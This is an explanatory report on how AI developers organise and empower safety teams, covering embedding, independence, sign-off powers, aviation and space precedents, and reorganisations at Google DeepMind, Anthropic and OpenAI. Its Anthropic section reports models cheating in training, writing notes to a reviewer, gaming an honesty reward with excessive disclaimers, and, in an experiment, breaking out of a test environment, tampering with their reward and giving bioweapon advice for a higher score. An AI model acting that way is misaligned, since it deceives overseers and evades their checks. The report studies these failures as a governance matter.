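People tend to listen to colleagues they know, so a product manager may take a concern more seriously from an embedded engineer who fixed a bug for them last month than from a reviewer they have never met. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed relied on personal relationships to get things done, and several said that others listened to their concerns because they were senior. One interviewee took screenshots of a system's worst results and sent them around the company to build support.

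The same interviews show that this influence is fragile. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team saw ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the team to talk to each other, and more senior people made the decisions. If influence depends on a particular person, the product loses it when that person changes jobs, and a newcomer with the same title has to build it again.

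Product teams can also influence the engineers embedded in them. Practitioners in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in the team's standard measures, such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left. These measures may be unrelated to the harm an engineer prevented. An engineer whose promotion depends on them has a reason to postpone safety projects that don't also please customers.

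Embedding can leave some products much better protected than others, because so much depends on the individual and the team. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*. Researchers from Stanford University worked with staff of the luxury group LVMH to assess AI use across its more than 50 largely independent business units. Headquarters had issued a charter of principles and left each unit to work out how to follow it. Practice varied by region and function, and responsibility for overseeing risks was inconsistent. The problem is likely to be milder at an AI company, because LVMH mostly sells goods rather than AI models and its units have far more freedom than a typical product team.

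The engineers may also do the same work twice. Suppose an engineer on Larkfield's chat team and another on its API team each write a detector for messages about self-harm. They choose different thresholds, so the chat app blocks a message that the API lets through. Larkfield also has to track two sets of weaknesses, and when attackers find a way around one detector, the engineer who repairs it may not know that the other exists.

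Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest common standards, a central advisory group, and local teams that decide how to apply the standards. For Larkfield this would mean one self-harm detector with a minimum threshold, which each embedded engineer could make stricter but not looser. The proposal is sensible, but the researchers had not yet shown that it works better than the arrangement they studied.

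### How far the interviews apply to safety engineers

The people in these studies had different jobs from most safety engineers at AI companies. Of Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees, only four worked in engineering and three in machine-learning research. The others worked in product management, policy, law, strategy, human resources, marketing or sales. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and other interviewees, and left out people who only did research. Twenty-one were in the United States. The researchers recorded only 11 of the interviews and relied on written notes for the rest.

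The interviews also took place before AI companies had built large safety organisations. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some could not work out how to mention it in their performance reviews. An engineer whom Anthropic employs to build classifiers does not have that problem, but a champion might, because the product manager who writes the champion's review may see the half a day a week spent on safety as lost time.

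The newer review covers a much larger and more recent body of work, but it also has limitations. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, only two used controlled experiments, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. More than 120 of the papers mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work less priority than other AI development. That is a count of papers, not companies, and frustrated people may be more willing to give interviews. Still, so many separate studies are unlikely to have found the same complaint by chance.

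The findings about deadlines probably carry over best, since a launch date puts similar pressure on a classifier engineer and a fairness specialist. Those about unpaid work and unclear roles carry over least. The findings about isolation fall in between, because a large safety group can support the engineers it sends out only if it keeps in touch with them. Neither group of researchers set out to compare embedded engineers with central ones. Two AI developers have published more direct evidence about their own teams.

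### Google DeepMind's move into production

In 2024 Google DeepMind split its safety and alignment staff into several groups. One, AGI Safety & Alignment, worked on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Another, Gemini Safety, did the safety training for the then-current Gemini models. AGI Safety & Alignment estimated that it had 30 to 50 people, including its Frontier Safety staff, depending on who counted as a member. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024.

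The first group deliberately kept some distance from the product. A member argued in 2024 that most of the work needed to make current models safe had little to do with the problems the group studied, and guessed that focusing on that work would slow the group's research about tenfold. The member still thought some practical work was worthwhile, because it revealed problems that researchers would not have imagined and because they would eventually have to apply their methods.

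*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says the group now focuses more on "landing things in production". Rohin Shah leads the group, and Farquhar is a member. The group had previously avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Deep Alignment, a fairly new part of the group, picks projects that should also help with future models, then works closely with the Gemini teams to get them into production.

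Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. Methods for aligning current models should carry over to the models that will speed up AI research, because the two now seem similar enough. Choices made today may also shape later models. And if progress is very fast, the next few Gemini models could be doing that research themselves, so the group would have to align those models rather than a distant successor.

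Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, helped build probes into Gemini's protections against misuse, for example. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals instead of its text output. The change was complex because it affected many parts of the infrastructure that runs the model. The group says people started well before they needed the result because of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

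In 2024 much of the work under that framework took place inside the group itself, but Shah and Farquhar now describe it as spread over a very large number of teams across Google. The group tries to turn difficult judgements into rough measurements, so that other people can make routine decisions without consulting a specialist each time. One such measurement, of a model's overall capability, helps staff choose which models most need a full assessment. This approach can help a limited number of specialists support more decisions, provided the measurements are good enough for the people who rely on them.

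In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin why it is so hard to put safety work into a product. Google has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run it on a single system. The result has to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, answer quickly, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred requirements in all. A change meant to improve one of them can unexpectedly damage others.

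Having many requirements slows the work because a safety change that is unlikely to harm any one of them can still be likely to harm at least one. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of harming each of 100 requirements, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it harms none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it will harm at least one about 63% of the time. If engineers make three changes together and the model then gets worse at Hindi, they also have to find out which change was responsible.

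Shah concludes that a company can make only a few safety changes at a time, even when its staff care about safety. He advises people who want a change to set out exactly what the developers should do and to show why it will not hurt the other requirements. Someone outside the training team would find it very difficult to show this, which is a strong argument for embedding safety engineers in the team. Filters that run outside the model are much easier to update, so a shared platform team can often respond to a new attack faster than the training team can.

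Shah also said that his group had more ideas than it could put into practice. Over the previous year or two, it had come to need more people willing to "do the obvious thing and land it", and software engineering had become more important relative to machine-learning research. He added that engineers still need research skills to test whether a change works. Shah was describing his own group at one company, and the group's 2026 account matches his description partly because he helped to write it. That account lists plenty of research alongside the production work, and gives no figures for how many projects reached Gemini or how much safer they made it.

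### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

Anthropic's month-long freeze in April 2026 is the most detailed public example of a company asking model builders to do safety work themselves. These builders are responsible for training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards.

Anthropic did not notice until late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, and afterwards it began building tools to watch for this. These grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview's training, partly because the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic then changed the environments to keep the model from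 learning these habits again.

The central checks fell behind that spring partly because a person had to decide on each flagged environment. Staff also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Configuration mistakes in code that had become messy over the years caused the problem.

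During the freeze, central teams rebuilt the shared system while owners repaired their own environments. Every environment and reward now had to follow an agreed specification, with technical protections against accidentally training on the chain of thought. The company also rebuilt its review process, and repaired environments had to be certified again before entering another training run.

The owner of a coding task knows what a correct solution should look like and can probably repair a loophole quickly. But the owner also wants the environment back in training and may be too ready to believe it works. A check by someone else guards against this, and the common specification stops each owner from inventing a different standard.

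Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes, broken tasks and faulty settings, and reinstated them only after repairs. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say whether these reviewers were the environments' owners or central staff. The difference matters because owners might dismiss a warning to keep their work in use, while central reviewers might do so because they do not understand the task.

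Suppose, as an invented example of how dismissals can matter, that a company has 1,000 environments, 100 of them flawed. Its monitor catches 90 of the flawed ones but also flags 45 good ones, so a third of its 135 warnings are false alarms. Seeing this many may lead reviewers to doubt the other warnings. If they wrongly dismiss one correct warning in ten, nine flawed environments go back into training, which raises the number that get through from ten to 19. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss and expects to work more closely with owners to reduce false alarms.

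To see what bad environments can do, the company also trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to get a higher score from the program grading it. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Because the experiment deliberately concentrated bad environments, it cannot show how much the few that slipped through harmed Anthropic's real models. It does show that building training tasks is safety work, even when the people doing it don't have safety in their job titles.

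### The transfer of 150 product engineers

In the same month Anthropic also moved many people between teams. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because attackers would want to steal Mythos and because staff were running many autonomous agents. The team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen security, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

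Besides the roughly 150 product engineers, some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work. Such criteria are safer than a fixed return date, which could let a team leave with the work half done. They also give engineers who want to return to their old projects a reason to finish, or to argue that they have finished. Anthropic has not published the criteria or said who decided that a team had met them.

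The results Anthropic lists include fewer accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. Changes like these suit a temporary transfer because they keep working, with some upkeep, after the engineers leave. Monitoring is a poorer fit because someone has to read the alerts every week. The 150 extra engineers helped strengthen the systems Anthropic was worried about in April, but the effort left out most evaluations, where the hacking-test incidents came to light in July.

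## Independence and the authority to stop a release

Safety engineers embedded in a product team know the product well, but they share the team's deadlines and often depend on its managers. A company can instead keep some safety staff separate from the people who build and sell its models, and give them a say in whether a release goes ahead. Companies often call such a team independent, but the term means little unless they also explain whom the team is independent of and what it can do about a bad test result.

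### Four tests of independence

To judge how independent a safety team is, it helps to know who sets its pay and budget, who can overrule it, whether it can reach the board of directors, and whether it sees the evidence it needs.

At Larkfield, the chief executive sets the head of safety's salary and the size of the safety group, and can launch a product over the group's objections. The head of safety speaks to the board only when the chief executive arranges it. Suppose also that the testers receive each new version of the coding agent a week before launch, with whatever notes its developers choose to send. The safety group is then fairly independent of the three product directors, who don't control its pay, but not of the chief executive. It also relies on the product teams for much of its evidence.

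No team scores perfectly on these tests of independence, because somebody has to pay it. Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. If Larkfield moved its testers to a separate office with a budget from the board, no product manager could punish them for a bad report, but the testers might stop hearing about new features.

### Advice, sign-off and veto

A safety team that can only advise on a release leaves the decision to someone else. Larkfield's head of safety might write a memo warning that the coding agent deletes files it shouldn't, and the chief executive might read it and launch anyway. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

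A sign-off rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, because they cannot go ahead until the head of safety approves. If the head of safety has only a veto, a launch goes ahead unless they stop it. The two powers have different effects when the safety team has nothing to report. Suppose the testers finish in time for eight of Larkfield's ten launches in a year. The other two wait under a sign-off rule, but under a veto they go ahead untested unless the head of safety is willing to block a product without a test result to justify the decision.

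The power to withhold sign-off or stop a release depends on who can override it. If the chief executive can sign in the head of safety's place, the safety sign-off is only advisory. If only the board can override the objection, the chief executive has to explain to the directors why the company should launch anyway, and there will be a record of that explanation.

A strong veto may also block too many launches if the person who holds it will be blamed for a harmful launch but not for a late one. The company then loses sales, and customers wait for a product that might have been safe enough. This is one reason to let the board overrule a veto instead of making it final. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these powers works. A head of safety who has never blocked a launch may work with careful product teams, or may know that the chief executive would reverse the decision.

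### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk using the "three lines" model. The first line consists of the people who run the business and manage the risks it creates. The second line gives them expert help, but also monitors and challenges how they manage those risks. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the first two and reports to the board. It is meant to be independent of the managers who control the other two lines.

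Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI companies. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, answering to executives such as the chief technology officer. The second line would include the risk management and legal teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole risk process. Internal auditors would form the third line and report to the board's audit committee. Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee, so Schuett argues that they need internal auditors as allies inside the company. He made the case for internal audit at greater length in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

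Of Larkfield's 30 safety engineers, 21 are first line because they help to run the product. Seven train the model, nine build safeguards, and five monitor use and respond to incidents. The other nine, six testers and three risk assessors, do something closer to second-line work because they judge whether the model and its protections are good enough. All 30 report to the head of safety, who therefore has to tell the chief executive whether filters built by the head of safety's own staff work. Larkfield has no third line. It could start one by hiring an auditor, whom the board would appoint and pay, to check whether the testers' reports match what the company launched.

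Schuett would probably hesitate to put the nine testers and assessors in the second line. He observes that technical safety teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and suggests that companies should generally avoid giving them this duty. But he cites a common criticism of the model, that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line. At an AI company, the people with that expertise are mostly technical safety staff. Larkfield could reasonably compromise by giving a risk officer outside the safety group the formal responsibility and the right to assign tests to the nine.

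The model has other weaknesses. Second-line staff may work so closely with profit-seeking colleagues that they come to share their appetite for risk. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Several layers of checking can produce a false sense of security, because each may rely on the others. xAI's view that safety is everyone's job carries a similar risk.

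There is little evidence that the model works, although it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. There was some evidence about internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and the survey measured managers' perceptions rather than actual changes in risk. Schuett argues for the model mainly on the grounds that it is plausible. He expects it to expose risks that nobody owns, such as one that two teams each assume the other is handling. An auditor at Anthropic with a list of every place where the company ran Claude might have found the unprotected contractor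 platform sooner.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

Accident investigations in other industries give more detailed evidence of what can happen when safety staff depend on the people they oversee. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers who suspected damage sought images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

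The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The board also found that the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not do its own detailed analyses. Pressure over cost and schedule could therefore affect safety decisions without anyone intending it.

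The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

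NASA created such an authority and later reorganised it. Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded that they opposed the launch, because foam on the tank might still come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. The officials were independent enough to object openly to the head of the agency, but they could not veto his decision.

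An AI company would find it hard to copy this arrangement in full. NASA had a written requirement that the tank should not shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but over the years it came to tolerate breaches. An independent authority could have enforced that requirement. AI developers have few requirements as exact, and experts disagree about what score on a biology test should stop a release. A shuttle launch is also a single, irreversible event, whereas a developer can release a model to a few testers first and, if the model runs on the company's own computers, add filters or withdraw it later. But an AI model can cause harm before its release. Anthropic's hacking-test incidents happened during evaluations, so an authority that examined only releases would have missed them.

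### Boeing's delegated certification staff

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. They judge whether a design meets the FAA's rules, but the manufacturer pays them. On paper, the Boeing employees who did this work had part of a government regulator's authority, which is more than any internal safety team at an AI company has.

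In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the final report of the committee's investigation, which found cases in which Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had failed to represent its interests. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the representatives knew about this test but did not tell the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

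Boeing later reorganised the unit, but it still paid the representatives, whose authority came from the FAA. An expert panel that the FAA convened at Congress's direction reported in February 2024 that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and who would be furloughed first.

The comparison with AI is weakest on regulation. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and it can take back work it has delegated. Internal reviewers at an AI company mostly use powers that their employer gave them and can remove. The lesson about pay probably carries over better, because a tester whose manager wants to launch faces similar pressure in either industry. Neither the Boeing nor the Columbia investigation can show how often such pressure leads to disaster, because both began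 with an accident, and organisations with similar arrangements that have avoided accidents rarely receive the same scrutiny.

### Google's transfer of its AI responsibility team

In August 2026 Google decided to move its AI responsibility team, which had roughly 90 people, from Google DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move would put this safety team further from the people who build Google's models. The Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo broke the story after reviewing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September. By then Google DeepMind had a new leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whose appointment Google had announced in early August in *The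 next chapter of our AI momentum*.

The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. It is separate from Rohin Shah's alignment researchers, who work with the Gemini teams. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* gives a fuller account of the Journal's report. Team members worried that their research would become less independent and that threats would be harder to spot. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

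Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It told the Journal that many teams across the company work on safety, and that the responsibility teams would have more influence on the safety of its models and products once they worked more closely with one another. All three accounts of the dispute depend on the Journal's reporting. The email is good evidence for the transfer, but the staff who objected are anonymous, and it is unclear how many of the 90 agreed with them.

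The transfer may have given the team more independence from model developers but less from the company's public position. Judged by who controls pay and budget, it could look like an improvement, because managers who want to launch the next Gemini model would no longer run the team that looks for reasons to delay it. But the team's new managers have their own interests. If the team found that a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon while lobbyists in the same organisation were telling lawmakers that Google's protections are adequate, the finding would be awkward for those managers.

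Losing access to evidence is the bigger worry. A tester who works near the developers may hear, months before anyone writes a formal test request, that the next model has learned to plan laboratory work. Google could protect this access by giving the team early versions of each model and a place in the developers' planning meetings, and by requiring the team's results before any release. If the team had these rights, the new reporting line might matter little, but otherwise the staff's fears look well founded.

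Google has used both arrangements before. According to OODA Loop, an earlier team, Responsible Innovation, which reviewed internal projects against the company's AI principles, was part of global affairs until Google began restructuring it in early 2024. In April of that year, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it would move other responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Staff gave a similar reason in 2026 for staying in DeepMind.

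DeepMind also has two safety councils, described in its *Responsibility & Safety*. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs are the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice-president for responsibility, Helen King. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, works on extreme risks from AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. That description predates the transfer, so the responsibility chief may no longer work inside DeepMind, and the councils may have changed.

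Both councils seem to be mainly advisory. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Legg's council makes recommendations on safety measures and the other advises research and product teams. In December 2025, however, Google DeepMind (2025) also credited the Responsibility and Safety Council with implementing technical and policy measures to reduce risks, which goes beyond advice.

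Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) names a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves model releases. Other forums review the applications built on those models. A separate AGI Futures Council, which includes members of Alphabet's board, advises the board and managers on long-term risks and opportunities. Testers might be able to reach the directors through this council, but Google doesn't describe it as a place to appeal against a launch.

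In April 2026, Google revised its policy on severe risks and added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the new section thin. The section mentions escalation procedures but not who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post is positive about other changes, including stronger protection against insider threats. The missing details may matter more to the responsibility team than which part of Google employs it.

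### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic is more open about who decides. Its Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer a role that resembles sign-off, but the officer shares it with the chief executive.

When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder would be harder for a chief executive to overrule or dismiss than an ordinary manager. But someone who leads a company's research also has an interest in releasing the resulting models, and would belong to the first line in the three lines model. Larkfield could avoid this conflict by giving the role to someone with no research or product duties, though that person would probably have less influence over the chief executive.

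The officer's power also depends on what the policy requires. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. An officer who wanted to stop a release could have pointed to a missing protection and to that commitment.

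Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, in force since July, separates the company's own plans from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some firm commitments remain, such as keeping its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the original ones. For many other decisions, the company will publish why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks.

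The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause by one company can't stop the others. But replacing a rule with a judgement about whether benefits justify risks weakens the officer's position, because a chief executive who disagrees with the officer no longer has to admit to breaking a rule. NASA's investigators wanted the agency's technical authority to own the requirements for much the same reason. Anthropic would reply that nobody can yet specify exactly which tests and protections future models will need.

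The policy provides some access to people above the chief executive. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's directors. The trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. An earlier version of the policy had already committed Anthropic to a process for staff to report possible breaches anonymously. These reports can reach a senior officer without going through the manager whose launch is at stake.

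### Outside evaluators inside the company

Companies can also bring in people they don't employ. Schuett lists three disadvantages of outside auditors compared with internal ones: they may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and an audit usually covers only one point in time. Proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with accounts on internal systems and long-term access, are meant to fix all three.

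During a three-week visit, a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring by attacking it, which led to some repairs. A permanent evaluator could also check whether the repairs lasted and whether the company had extended the monitoring to its newest tools.

One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can watch the work every day. The commission pays them and has limited how long they can stay at one plant, because inspectors who spend years with the same colleagues may become less willing to criticise them. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, worked for the company while exercising the regulator's authority.

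An evaluator inside an AI company would face the same four tests. If the company pays the evaluator and can end the contract at any time, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. A fixed term would help, and so would payment from a fund that several developers contribute to. The evaluator also needs permission to publish, or at least to write to the board. An evaluator with no power to stop a release can still influence it if the chief executive knows that the public will read the objection. Companies would reasonably insist on removing details that could help attackers or competitors, so someone would have to settle disputes over what to cut.

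Current commitments fall short of this. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports once its models can replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. This would give outsiders authority over releases, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the industry. Google's framework allows for outside involvement "as needed", and the *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* post criticises it for not saying when outsiders would be involved or what information they would receive.

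Anthropic also recommends that, at the same level of capability, developers have controls that even their chief executives cannot bypass. Without them, a senior person with enough access could switch on a model despite a rule against releasing it or using it inside the company, and neither an officer nor an evaluator could prevent this alone.

### Legal duties on internal structure

Legislators have begun to ask who is responsible for risk inside AI companies. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, and that chapter's section on responsibility closely resembles the three lines model.

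Companies that sign this chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the code, the following arrangement is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company handles risk. The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors them. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance that the system works. Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which covers two of the four tests.

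Larkfield would need to add an audit role and a board committee. Its head of safety could probably serve as the monitoring executive, but also manages seven engineers who help train the model. If training counts as a core research activity, the head of safety would be both managing and monitoring that work. Larkfield could have the seven report to the research director instead, but their pay would then depend on someone with a training deadline.

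California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less structure. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its safety processes, but the company chooses those practices. A developer whose safety team is only advisory could comply, provided it described the arrangement accurately and met the law's other requirements.

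SB 53 does more for individual employees. It bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If Larkfield were large enough for the law to apply, a tester who believed the coding agent posed a catastrophic danger could get a report to the board without the chief executive's permission. But if reports were shared only once a quarter, the agent might have been on sale for almost three months before the directors read the report.

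## OpenAI's reorganisations from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff at least six times since 2023. Leaked memos and public resignations make these changes easier to follow than those at other AI developers, though many details come from journalists who saw internal documents or spoke to unnamed staff. Some of the changes gave people new managers or colleagues, while others did little more than drop a team's name, though headline writers tend to present each one as the end of a safety team.

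### The division of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work by how distant the danger seemed. Safety Systems worked on models already in use, such as those in ChatGPT. Preparedness, a new team under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor on leave, assessed catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. Superalignment, under the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, looked for ways to control future AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a large share of its computing power.

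None of the three teams could stop a launch. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023, the chief executive made launch decisions by default, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group of staff, and the board could reverse them. Closing or merging teams therefore took no formal release authority from them, though they could still lose staff, computing power and the attention of decision-makers.

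### Two closures in 2024

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then moved their researchers into its broader research organisation, as The Information reported two weeks later. The researchers presumably got new managers. They could continue the same research, but without the two leaders who had argued for it.

In the middle of that year, OpenAI moved Madry to a job on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him as head of Preparedness, which kept its name. A former senior employee later told a journalist that Madry had at one point been the only safety leader with any real power. If so, the team lost influence even though its formal position did not change.

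OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The team had advised OpenAI on whether it and the wider world were ready for AGI, which was closer to policy than to safety engineering. Brundage wrote that no leading lab was ready, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. His colleagues moved to other departments. OpenAI lost an internal critic, but probably few of the people who built or tested its safeguards.

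### The Safety Advisory Group

In April 2025 a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had consolidated all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, and the chair would change each year. Candela had just left Preparedness for hands-on engineering work on healthcare products. The spokesperson said the Preparedness team's work was spread across several teams that evaluated models and built protections.

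Staff who test a new model tell the group what the model can do and how well the planned safeguards work. The group judges whether the model has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, can accept or reject the recommendation. Bringing the advice together made it clearer who should raise an objection, but it did not change who had the authority to act on it.

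Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. A one-year term as chair that began in early 2025 would have ended by then, so the departure may not have left the group without a chair.

### Mission Alignment and Altman's role in early 2026

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, which may overstate how much research it did. Dataconomy describes it as a group that explained the company's goals to staff and the public, though it was also supposed to help ensure that AI followed human intent in high-stakes situations. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and was to study how the world would respond to AGI. The closure probably made little difference to the engineers working on OpenAI's products.

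In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres. By July the chief research officer, Mark Chen, was announcing who would manage the safety teams, so they had probably joined his organisation by then.

This change of reporting line may have mattered more than the closure of Mission Alignment. Under the framework published in 2025, the chief executive or an appointee still made the final decision on a risky release. If Altman kept that decision, the people with the evidence now had to go through at least one other executive to reach him. Chen may understand the tests better than Altman, but he is also responsible for delivering new models.

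### The merger of July 2026

In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, and made her vice-president of research and safety. Wired reported the change from an internal memo by Chen, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises that report. At about the same time, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. His work covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities.

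Saachi Jain, who already led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent head. OpenAI therefore kept that role, with Glaese above it, although Engadget presented Glaese as Heidecke's replacement.

Chen argued that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them much more often. Suppose testers find a problem just before launch, and fixing the model's training takes four weeks. That is about 15% of the time between releases if the company releases a model every 26 weeks, but two-thirds if it releases one every six weeks. On the shorter schedule, work on the next model is already well under way by the time the fix is finished. A safety engineer who had helped to plan the training might have prevented the problem.

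However, faster releases also strengthen the case for keeping safety staff separate, because someone who manages both research and safety has more chances to put a launch date ahead of a bad test result. That manager faces the choice about twice a year on the slower schedule and almost nine times a year on the faster one.

Chen told Wired that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, which is less than a right to stop a launch. The merger changed the reporting line and perhaps how early safety staff join a project, but there is no public sign that it changed who decides on releases.

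### The dispute over Preparedness

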